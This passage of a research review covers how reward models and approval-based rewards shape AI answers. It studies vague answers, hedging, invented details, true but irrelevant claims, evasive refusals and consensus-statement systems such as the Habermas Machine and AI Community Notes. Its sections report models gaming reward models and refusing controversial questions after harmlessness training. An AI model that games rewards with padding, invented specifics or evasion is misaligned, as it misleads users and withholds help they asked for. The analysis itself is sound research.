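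When a language model rewrites an answer to be vaguer, it also changes other things, such as word choice and tone, and a reward model may respond to those changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o answer each question, rewrite the answer to be vaguer, and then rewrite the vague version to be specific again. They discarded the original and compared the two rewrites, so that both texts would contain any side effects of GPT-4o's rewriting.

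The first rewrite had to touch on many aspects of the topic without giving detail on any. The second had to be about the same length but go deeper into the most relevant aspect. For example, one question was about how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. The vague answer had entries such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", with a general remark under each. The specific answer discussed particular kinds of language model and how to train them for the task.

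All 100 questions were about research on language processing, because vagueness is clearly a flaw in an answer to a scientific question. Three of the researchers chose the better answer in each pair by majority vote. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, then scored the same pairs.

The reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The researchers split two to one on about 43% of the pairs, so even a perfect reward model would sometimes have disagreed with the majority, but probably not half the time. The team also asked three chatbots, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to pick the better answer directly. The chatbots' choices differed most from the human ones on vagueness and length.

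The apparent preference for vague answers may partly be a preference for lists. In the example above, the vague answer is a labeled list, while the specific one is written in paragraphs. In a separate test, making an answer more structured raised its score 89.5% of the time.

Whether a high score for a vague answer is an error depends on whose approval the reward is meant to predict. The readers in this test were experts who could tell a substantial answer from an empty one. An agreement-based reward is meant to predict the approval of ordinary people on each side, some of whom may rate a broad overview as highly as the reward models did. For those people, the high score would be an accurate prediction, and the problem would be an approval effect.

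Bharadwaj and colleagues removed much of the bias with further training. They took pairs from the training data in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the losing answer vague, and trained the reward models on 1,000 of these new pairs. The vague answer's share of wins fell by 30 percentage points. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 23 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 36), and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The models still disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the test pairs. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both the further training and the test, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style of vagueness.

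A developer with a separate reward model for each political group could apply the same fix, but would have to check it for each group, because taking the minimum of the models' scores does not remove a bias the models share.

### What an automatic search found

Bharadwaj and colleagues decided in advance which five features to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to search for biases instead. The search starts with answers from several models and the rewards they received. One language model suggests features that might explain the high scores, and another rewrites answers to add or remove each feature. The program keeps features that raise the reward but make answers worse, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then tries variations on them.

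The team applied this to a leading open reward model from the company Skywork, on 20 topics. The search found 17 candidate biases, and 10 held up on new questions. The oddest was that putting three spaces between words often raised the score on questions about the AI's political opinions.

Vagueness is not on the list, but that is weak evidence that the reward model doesn't favor it. The team set up the search to avoid features that would require major changes to an answer, and making a specific answer vague is a major change.

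Some of the results suggest the opposite problem, that the reward model favors invented specifics. When users asked about events that never happened, the search suggested that an unsourced quotation from a named official would raise the score. Wang and colleagues then added invented details to answers about such events. The details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, which in the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to winning 93% of comparisons. Claude preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. Optimizing for a bridging score computed from a reward model like this one could produce detailed versions of the persuasive false notes that Li and colleagues fear.

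Wang and colleagues warn that a language model may never learn to exploit a given bias in a reward model. If the bias favored three spaces between words, for example, training would have few such answers to reinforce, because models hardly ever write that way. Vague sentences and invented details are already common in what models write, so biases toward them are more likely to matter.

### Penalties for admitting doubt

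Several tests have found that reward models penalize hedging, which suggests that they don't favor every kind of low-content answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had an open reward model score the opening words of possible replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure it's" averaged 0.82, and expressions of doubt such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86.

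The human ratings used to train that reward model also favor plain answers over doubtful ones, but much less strongly. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, people chose doubtful answers 9% less often than plain ones. By contrast, a 5.9-point gap between the reward model's scores implies that the plain answer would win more than 99% of the time. Scoring only the opening words of an answer is unusual, so the model may exaggerate people's preference less than this gap suggests.

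The language models of the time changed in the same direction. In the GPT-3 family, the original model and a version trained only to follow instructions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed certainty more often.

Those models are old, but newer ones also penalize expressed doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the best available. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Even when X was wrong, all five gave the direct version the higher score more often. Adding the expression of doubt to the correct answer also cut the models' accuracy at picking it out by an average of 22.6%.

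This bias was easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on answers that did and didn't express doubt, averaged the difference, and removed that component before the model computed its score. The reward models then tended to favor doubt when they would otherwise have picked the wrong answer, and directness when they would have picked the right one. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

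Other biases were harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that the reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then failed to rank the right answer first between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. In an agreement-based reward, this bias would favor answers that side with whoever is asking, which is a different problem from blandness. Several of the newer reward models also penalized long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an earlier bias toward length. This penalty could lead to answers with fewer claims, whatever their politics.

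A reward model that penalized admitted doubt and overrated vagueness would push answers toward confident generalities. The vague answer about the minimum wage, for example, has no hedges and no checkable claims. Training on such a reward could reduce both, and a developer who tracked only hedging would think the answers had improved.

The evidence for this combination comes from different reward models, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models than most of those in Fein and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues searched one of Fein and colleagues' five models, but it is known to be biased against doubt and toward invented detail, so it might push answers toward confident falsehoods instead of vagueness. Running the rewriting test on that model would show how it scores vague answers.

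Both tests of how reward models score expressions of doubt used questions with one right answer, such as the capital of a country. Doubt makes an answer to those questions less useful, but doubt about whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment may be accurate. Reward models may also score admitting ignorance ("I'm not entirely sure") differently from reporting a disagreement ("some economists argue").

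### More hedging after DPO

A study of image descriptions shows that the kind of hedge, or the kind of task, can reverse the result. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a common method for training models to describe pictures accurately, in which an AI judge, GPT-4V, rates descriptions by several models and developers use those ratings as preferences for DPO.

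The judge's ratings favored hedging. In pairs of descriptions of similar length, the preferred descriptions contained 2,664 phrases such as "appears to be" and "possibly", 1.48 times as many as the 1,794 in the rejected ones. After training on these ratings, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a fairly small model, hedged 2.3 times as often as before on the same three sets of test questions.

| Test set | Hedges before | Hedges after | Answers with a hedge before | Answers with a hedge after |
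|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

These are total counts, so longer answers could explain some of the increase. The counted phrases also include "suggesting" and "indicating", which may introduce an inference instead of weakening a claim.

Some of the hedges were probably warranted, because the model made many mistakes. On Object HalBench, 14% of the objects it mentioned before training were not in the picture, and 53% of its descriptions contained at least one such object. After training, those figures fell to 11% and 44%. A model that makes fewer mistakes should need fewer hedges, unless it was hedging too little before. Once every description contains a hedge, readers can't use hedging to tell which 44% contain an error. A hedge could still help if it were attached to the right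 object, but the counts don't show where the hedges were.

Liang and colleagues also trained the model with a different score, which measures how well the concepts in a description match those the model detects in the picture. The descriptions this score preferred had almost exactly as many hedges as the ones it rejected. Training on it reduced errors much further. On AMBER, 17% of the resulting descriptions mentioned something not in the picture, compared with 33% after training on the judge's ratings, so accuracy did not require frequent hedging.

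But the more accurate model also described less. It mentioned 48% of the things listed for each picture in AMBER, down from 52% before training, while the model trained on the judge's ratings mentioned 54%, even though it had learned to hedge more. Coverage fell less, to 51%, when the team trained the model on its own descriptions instead of those by a fixed set of other models. It also made fewer errors than a model trained on a judge's ratings in the same way.

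Liang and colleagues tested whether judges reward the wording itself. They added hedges, an opening phrase such as "Based on the visual information in the image", and a sentence of filler to 96 of the model's answers, without changing the claims. Three newer judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all scored the padded versions slightly higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points. Since the team made all three changes at once, the hedges may account for only part of the gain.

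The task may explain why these judges rewarded hedges that reward models penalize elsewhere. A judge looking for false claims about a picture has less to object to in "the car appears to be red" than in "the car is red". Hedges could likewise make political claims harder to object to for people checking an answer for bias against their own side. This is only an analogy, since the judges were AI models and the pictures had nothing to do with politics. The DPO result is more directly relevant. DPO turned a moderate preference for hedging in the ratings into hedging in nearly all of a model's answers, and it would probably do the same if ratings from both political sides contained a similar preference.

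### True statements that miss the question

Rewarding accuracy can also make answers less useful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used reinforcement learning to make Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, more factual in long answers. During training, a program split each answer into claims and checked every claim against web searches. The simplest version of the reward was

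F / (T + 1)

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the searches supported. A model could raise this score by making only the claims it was surest of. The 1 in the formula is there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives a small advantage to longer answers. One correct claim out of one scores 0.5, and 20 out of 20 score 0.95.

Chen and colleagues then added a bonus for the number of supported claims, a bonus for relevance, or both. An answer earned the relevance bonus if a language model judged it better overall than the original model's answer to the same question. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

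| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and number of claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small bonus for number | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
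| All three, large bonus for number | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When rewarded only for accuracy, the model made more true claims than before, and a larger share of its claims were true, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers. Also rewarding the number of true claims raised both measures further, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers even less often. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

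The relevance bonus fixed this, raising the win rate to 54.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. The problem partly returned when the team gave a large bonus for the number of claims, even with the relevance bonus.

An agreement-based reward could have a similar weakness, because neither opposing groups nor fact-checkers have reason to object to a true and uncontroversial statement. The toy model allows an answer about the minimum wage that gives the rate and its history but omits the disputed effect on jobs.

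A reward based on approval would probably cause less of this than the accuracy reward, which didn't take the question into account. A person who asks about jobs and gets a history lesson can mark the answer down. The relevance bonus worked by asking for this kind of overall judgment. This check would be weaker if approval depended mainly on whether an answer seems fair, since an irrelevant history lesson can still be fair.

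The results also bear on a proposal to fix bland answers by giving extra reward for information. If the bonus counts every true claim, a model can earn it with statements nobody needed. The bonus would have to count only claims that help answer the question, and developers would still have to watch its size. Chen and colleagues did not have people rate the answers, so the win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgment. GPT-4o was one of the three chatbots whose choices differed from people's on vagueness and length, so it may have missed some losses of detail or found some where there were none.

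### Evasive answers from harmlessness training

The best-known example of a model that learned to avoid questions comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness ratings, raters tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and compared its replies. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported that the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, which they attributed to raters rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests.

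An empty reply can't do any harm, so raters were right to rate it highly for harmlessness, and a more accurate reward model would have learned to reward evasion more reliably. In this respect the case resembles an approval effect more than a reward-model error. Anthropic dealt with the problem by changing what it rewarded. In the second paper, it aimed for an assistant that explained its objections to a harmful request instead of dodging it.

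*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also lists overcautious replies among the known results of optimizing too hard against a reward model. To detect such failures, the paper proposes a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping mainly what matters for predicting preferences. Answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model's weaknesses tend to have numbers far from those of the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore stop training when too many answers become outliers.

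This worked for four language models on 15 sets of questions, but it may miss vague political answers. The method looks for unusual answers, and language models already give many vague ones before any training on approval, so it may not detect that they have become much more common.

Under agreement-based rewards, as under the harmlessness ratings, an answer can win just by avoiding objections. But someone rating replies to a request for bomb-making instructions doesn't want the information, while someone who asks about taxes does. The survey by Stray and colleagues found that people on both sides approve of answers that include their own side's case, which an evasive answer leaves out. Evasion should therefore work less well on ordinary political questions than it did on harmful ones. It could still work on subjects such as abortion, where some people object to hearing the other side at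 all.

### Multiplying balance by helpfulness

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to treat matching requests from the left and the right alike, and guarded against empty answers from the start. They found unequal treatment in GPT-5.5, for example, which gave a long list of harms when asked to criticize Christianity but declined to attack Islam and offered a more guarded critique instead.

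Political Consistency Training uses reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. For some requests, a judge scores only how helpful the reply is. For others, the judge compares the reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning text on the same topic, both written in advance by a language model. It then places the reply on a scale from 1 to 5, and the midpoint, 3, earns the highest reward.

Phan and colleagues argue that the balance score alone would push a model toward uniform caution, because a model that hedges everything, refuses, or merely says that there are two sides treats both sides equally. They therefore multiply the balance score by a helpfulness score, which is zero for a broken reply, small for a noncommittal one and large for a substantive one. Even a perfectly balanced reply then scores close to zero if it says nothing useful.

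The earlier toy model shows why it matters to multiply by an information score instead of adding it. When a contested claim lowered the score on the opposing side by 0.10, an answer with two shared claims scored 0.60, and one that added two contested claims scored 0.55. Suppose these answers score 0.5 and 1 for information. Adding the information score with a weight of 0.1 ties them at 0.65. Multiplying by it gives 0.30 and 0.55, so the more informative answer scores much higher, and an answer with no information scores zero however many people approve of it.

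The team trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on about 500 requests of each kind. They measured balance and helpfulness with GPT-5.5, a different judge from the one they used in training.

| Model | Balance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Both scores increased a great deal, and the small trained model beat every leading model the team tested. It also did well on requests that looked quite different from those in training. On the paired requests from Anthropic's test of political bias, the share of pairs in which it treated both sides comparably rose from 82% to 98%.

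These results show that a model can learn political balance without becoming evasive, at least when the reward covers both balance and helpfulness. They don't show how evasive the model would have become without the helpfulness score. Another of the team's experiments, which used a prompt instead of training, offers a hint. When the team gave Claude models the instructions that Anthropic publishes for even-handedness, balance went up and helpfulness went down by about the same amount. If training on balance alone had the same effect, much stronger optimization could make the loss of helpfulness much larger.

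The judges' definition of helpfulness limits the comparison with agreement-based rewards. In the test, the model has to argue for or against something, and the judges take points off a reply that presents both sides without settling on one. That makes sense when the user has asked for a one-sided argument, but for an ordinary question it would penalize the balanced answers that people on both sides approve of most. A developer who used this method for a chatbot would need a different second score, one that counts the accurate and relevant claims in an answer instead of rating how firmly it takes a stand.

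The balance score is also only loosely related to approval. A judge decided whether each reply fell midway between two AI-written texts, but nobody asked liberals or conservatives what they thought of the replies, and a reply in the middle could still annoy both groups. The team didn't count claims either, so the rise in helpfulness may reflect fewer refusals and a more direct tone as much as any added specific information. The multiplication is the part of the method most worth copying, because it works with any measure of agreement and prevents an answer from succeeding on agreement alone.

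## Systems that write consensus statements

DeepMind has built two systems that select text by predicting how much people who disagree with each other will approve of it. The systems write statements for a group to endorse rather than answers to a user's question. They are still the closest existing trials of an agreement-based reward, because the team showed the statements to the same people whose approval it had predicted.

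### Selecting for agreement in a small group

Bakker and colleagues' best-of-16 system generates drafts with a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The team told earlier participants that a good statement is clear and coherent and justifies its position, then trained the model on drafts those participants had rated highly for quality. The model therefore learned to give reasons during this training, and the system optimizes for agreement mainly when it chooses among the 16 drafts.

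The team tested that choice by comparing the selected drafts with unselected drafts from the same model. On questions that had divided a group, the selected drafts included one that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of rounds, compared with 32% for the unselected drafts. Versions of Chinchilla without the extra training reached 32–34%, so the gain came from selection. Participants also rated the selected drafts higher for quality, which suggests that they didn't find these drafts lacking in reasons. But Bakker and colleagues warn that people may have used the quality ratings as another way to express agreement.

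The team compared aggregation rules by applying each one to the group's real ratings of the chosen statements. The statements chosen by each rule should have scored best on that rule, but none did. The only clear difference was in the wrong direction, as statements chosen by the mean had a higher minimum rating than those chosen by the minimum. This may be because the minimum depends on one person's predicted score, so a single bad prediction can decide the winner, whereas errors partly cancel out in a mean. If choosing by the minimum doesn't raise the lowest rating in this setup, the setup can't be used to test whether the minimum rule makes statements emptier.

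The best evidence about content comes from statements for which the team secretly gave the system the opinions of only three or four of the five group members. The excluded members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than the others did (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated quality about the same. If the winning statements had been too general for anyone to dislike, both sets of members should have agreed with them about equally, so the statements must have contained something that depended on whose opinions the system used. The gap is modest, and only a comparison with unselected drafts could show whether selection had narrowed it.

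### What the winning statements kept

Bakker and colleagues did not measure specificity, but printed several statements alongside the opinions they were based on. They picked one question, about whether to lower speed limits, at random from the divisive questions with three opinions. The three opinions total 123 words and, by a hand count, contain eight checkable claims, including that faster driving causes more pollution and that lower limits would reduce road deaths.

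The winning statement has 63 words and no specific checkable claims. According to it, current limits are appropriate, the authorities should "enforce speed limits more strictly" where there are many pedestrians, and people should learn how speed affects fuel efficiency and pollution, but it doesn't specify the effects. It also omits one member's proposal to lower the 30 mph limit in built-up areas, but it still answers the question clearly. The evidence was lost, which could happen whenever a model halves the length of a text.

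In another randomly chosen example, by contrast, the question was whether the government should subsidize house prices, and the system returned one member's opinion almost word for word, including the conditions that recipients should have a job and not claim benefits. Four of the five members were open to subsidies, so a specific proposal could win without the system having to weaken it.

Only one example, on banning smoking in the home, includes both a selected and an unselected statement with everyone's ratings. The unselected statement proposed a ban when children are present, to protect them from passive smoking, and its average agreement was 4.0 out of 7. The selected statement, which averaged 5.5, supported a ban in public places but not in the home, because the home is private. It left out children, although two of the four members had mentioned them. This kind of loss is expected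 if optimizing for agreement makes answers say less, but a single pair can't show how often it happens.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this approach into the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The research involved 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. A round works as follows:

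1. Each member privately writes an opinion, which averages 65 words.
2. A version of Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters writes 16 drafts of a group statement.
3. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners, and the members rank these themselves.
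6. The members write critiques of the top statement, and the system uses them to write and select revised statements.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election accounted for most of the high endorsement, based on tests with parts of the system removed. Selection among statements also accounted for much of the endorsement in the earlier system.

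### A simulated vote is not a single score

The Schulze method compares every pair of drafts by counting how many members prefer each. A draft that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no draft does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, with each chain measured by its weakest victory, and picks the draft with the strongest chains.

The method uses only the order of each member's preferences, so it avoids comparing scores between people. It also treats slight and strong preferences alike, which can change which draft wins. Suppose three members would give a specific draft 6 out of 7 and two would give it 2, while all five would give a general draft 5. The specific draft wins on rankings because three of the five prefer it, but the general draft has the higher average score, 5 compared with 4.4.

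| Rule | Specific draft | General draft | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.4 | 5.0 | General |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | General |
| Vote | 3 members | 2 members | Specific |

A vote lets a majority choose a specific statement that the minority dislikes, so it isn't strictly an agreement-based reward. A vote can also favor the general draft. If three members gave the specific draft 4 and two gave it 7, the general draft would win despite the specific draft's mean of 5.2. The Habermas Machine's results therefore can't show what would happen under a rule that requires approval from both sides.

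A vote also gives a draft no fixed score, because the result depends on which other drafts it competes against. Reinforcement learning could reward a draft for the share of contests it wins, but those contests would get harder as the drafts improved. Overoptimization would still be possible, because with enough drafts, a vote based on predicted rankings could pick one that wins only because of errors in the reward model's predictions.

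Selection from only 16 drafts is weak, though. In the earlier example, it reduced the number of claims by about a third of a standard deviation, too little to notice without counting. Reinforcement learning could reduce it by several times as much. Good results from these systems are therefore evidence that mild selection is safe, but they are little evidence about strong optimization.

### Clarity and information compared with human mediators

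For their main comparison of the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator and wrote a statement for the other five, who then compared it with one from the machine. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Neither the mediators nor the machine used critiques.

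Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly (odds ratio 1.36) and rated them higher for quality (odds ratio 1.54). The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. The machine's statements did not score significantly differently on whether they summarized opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing.

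The higher ratings for information are evidence that selecting for approval doesn't always produce empty text. But they don't show how much information selection removes, because the human mediators were also trying to win the group's approval and were paid for it. Comparing the machine's winning drafts with its losing ones would be more useful. Part of the difference may also come from length, since a statement that is 20% longer has more room for information. And outside raters judge how informative a text seems, which could reflect fluent writing as well as specific claims.

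Dong and colleagues' reanalysis, which linked ambiguity to fewer "strongly agree" ratings, used winning statements from this project.

### Does aiming for consensus blunt disagreement?

Critics of the Habermas Machine object to agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) collects several of their arguments. Optimizing for agreement may produce a shallow consensus that ignores conflicts of values and loses the stories and emotions behind people's opinions. Participants also can't tell whose views shaped which phrase. Volpe, one of the critics, argues that Habermas never wanted to steer deliberation toward consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the machine and, in Zaghouani's summary, argues that choosing what to optimize and how to combine opinions already commits the designers to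 a view of what deliberation is for.

Tessler and colleagues reply that critiques bring minority points back in. To test this, they used a model that turns text into lists of numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree" for each question. They estimated how much weight minority opinions had in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

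Members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64–68% of the time. The team ran another experiment with 245 participants to test whether people simply liked a text more when they had put more work into it. After writing critiques, participants compared statements from a version of the machine that was given the critiques with statements from a version that was not. They ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, and the difference remained after the team controlled for length.

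This is good evidence that critiques made the statements more acceptable, but weaker evidence that they added minority arguments. The 0.36 measures where a statement falls between two positions. A revision could move a statement toward the middle by adding the minority's best argument, or by softening the majority's claim until it hardly takes a side. Both would raise the minority's weight, but only the first would make the statement more informative.

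Agreement doesn't have to hide a conflict, though. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that a statement can say that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. People might endorse such a statement because it describes the dispute fairly. Zaghouani would make this a requirement, with each statement including a line that names any unresolved conflict of values. The proposed score for choosing among statements is

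α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well a statement reflects each cluster of opinions, and diversity does the same for minority clusters. Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. For a critique with an importance of 1, the penalty is 0.2 if the closest clause in the statement has a similarity of 0.8 to it, and 0.7 if the similarity is only 0.3.

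This would discourage statements that omit a subject altogether. It might not protect the details, because a general clause about "the effects of speed" could be quite similar to a critique that gives the number of deaths. The terms are also added together, so enough endorsement could make up for poor coverage unless the weights prevented it. Zaghouani presents the framework as a blueprint for others to test.

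### From five people to a thousand

The developers share some of the critics' concern about content. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that using the same procedure to optimize for endorsement in large groups might give "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They say the statements were informative in small groups but may not be in larger, more diverse ones.

The risk that a consensus statement loses content can depend on both the size of the group and the rule for combining opinions. Suppose each person has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a particular claim. The chance that nobody objects is 59% in a group of five but only 0.003% in a group of 100, so a rule that required everyone's approval would remove almost every such claim from a large group's statement. A majority vote would keep a claim that only 10% of people reject, whatever the group's size.

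Under any rule, a statement's length limits how much detail it can include. Five opinions of 65 words make 325 words, which the machine turns into a statement of about 126. A thousand such opinions would make 65,000 words, and a statement of the same length would have to leave out nearly all the details.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The system would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could read the statements from every stage, making it easier to see where a point had disappeared. However, the system would favor statements with higher approval at each stage, so a small bias against specific claims could build up over all three.

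### Scoring specificity separately from support

Counting checkable claims is a poor way to measure how much a consensus statement says, because these statements mostly say what people should do, and even a precise proposal may contain no factual claim. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists two separate qualities of a democratic process: whether its decisions are substantive and whether they represent the population. But a researcher also needs a way to measure substance.

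Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, provide one. Their rubric scores the specificity of a policy from 0 to 3, regardless of how many people support it:

- 0: an aim that anyone could accept, such as making hiring fair to everyone.
- 1: a direction only, such as raising the minimum wage.
- 2: at least one concrete number or condition, such as raising it to $15.
- 3: several connected details, such as raising it to $18, paying for this with a 10% tax on the top 1%, and giving small businesses a stipend.

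Separate scores cover justification (J, from 0 to 2) and whether the policy acknowledges other perspectives (P, 0 or 1). With S for specificity and V for validity, which is 0 for nonsense and 1 otherwise, overall quality is

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

A policy that gives only a direction scores 0.78 overall if it has a clear reason and acknowledges the other side, while "Raise the minimum wage to $15", with no reason given, scores 0.22. A researcher studying vagueness should therefore look at the specificity score, S, alone. Claude Opus 4.6's specificity scores closely matched those of two human coders on 12 test statements (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). It then applied the rubric to the full set of policies.

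A hand scoring of the DeepMind examples shows what the rubric adds.

| Statement | Words | Specific checkable claims | Specificity (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, selected | 63 | 0 | 1 |
| House prices, selected | 89 | 0 | 2 |
| Smoking at home, selected | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Smoking at home, unselected | 23 | 0 | 2 |

All four statements have the same claim count, but the rubric distinguishes the two with a definite condition. The score for the selected smoking statement is debatable because a grader might accept "public places" as a condition.

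Ravi and colleagues developed the rubric for an experiment in which people did the optimizing. They asked 44 university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic applicants. GPT-4.1 predicted how much each of 90 interviewed people would support a policy, and the students revised their drafts to raise the total predicted support. The most popular policies earned a $50 bonus. Some students could hear why each person agreed or disagreed, while the others saw only how support was distributed.

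Predicted support rose from about 50% to 70–75% in both groups, but overall quality averaged 0.46 for students who heard the reasons and 0.35 for those who didn't, mainly because the first group did more to acknowledge other perspectives. Specificity was similar, at 1.68 and 1.57. These averages cover all of a student's drafts, so they don't show whether policies became less specific as support rose.

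The students' comments suggest that some did. One who saw only the numbers tried to make a policy neutral by adding words that would "mask the meaning". Another, who had heard the reasons, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that their support score did not reward specificity and may have discouraged it. Specificity also varied by subject. Among students who heard the reasons, it averaged about 2.0 for policies on the minimum wage and about 1.3 for those on hiring, perhaps because a wage policy is likely to include a number.

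These tactics may have worked on GPT-4.1 without working on people. The model predicted the interviewees' answers on two ready-made policies with 82% accuracy, but the interviewees never rated what the students wrote. The predicted support for the vaguer versions could therefore reflect either what the interviewees would have approved or an error in the model's predictions.

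## AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes on X selects more AI text based on approval across political viewpoints than any other live system. AI programs write notes for real posts there, whereas DeepMind tested its consensus statements on people recruited for experiments. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. A year later, it was showing 86% more notes a day, an increase that Miller and colleagues credit partly to AI.

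The need to correct a particular post discourages vague notes, but an AI program can still avoid disapproval by staying silent.

### How the Community Writer works

The Community Notes team at SpaceXAI built the most productive AI writer, an open-source program called the Community Writer. From June 2 to 29, 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful. It works like this:

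1. X supplies posts that users have questioned. The largest feed has about 24,000 posts a day and includes posts that only one user has questioned, for example by asking the chatbot Grok whether they are true.
2. A small neural network predicts whether a post will ever get a helpful note, and the program skips the unpromising ones.
3. Two language models research the post. One is Grok 4.20, and the other is CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. Each can decline to write, or produce up to three drafts.
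4. ClaimOpinion, the classifier that predicts helpfulness, picks the best draft from each model.
5. Three filters look for reasons to reject these drafts. The first is a version of Grok trained to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and the last compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources.
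6. The program submits a surviving note and checks its ratings every 60 seconds. If another model predicts failure, the program deletes the note, sometimes after only three ratings.

CN Grok's extra training matters most for the question of overoptimization, but Miller and colleagues describe it only briefly. They used information about what people had found helpful to improve the model's research, judgment and presentation. They don't specify the training method, the reward or how much the training changed the model. They may have used reinforcement learning on a predicted bridging score, as Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, or just trained the model to imitate successful notes. Miller and colleagues also don't compare the two models' notes, although the program could submit one from each on a random 10% of posts.

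Choosing the best of three drafts is weak selection. The later steps discard far more, as the figures for the largest feed show.

| Stage | Posts | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | – |
| Predicted to be promising | 116,649 | 17% |
| At least one draft written | 76,787 | 66% |
| Note submitted | 8,981 | 12% |
| Note shown as helpful | 946 | 11% |

Choosing among drafts for the same post changes only how the note reads. When the filters reject every draft, the post gets no note from that attempt. Most of the selection in this system therefore affects which posts get a note, and researchers who studied only the published notes would miss this effect.

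### Pressure to be specific

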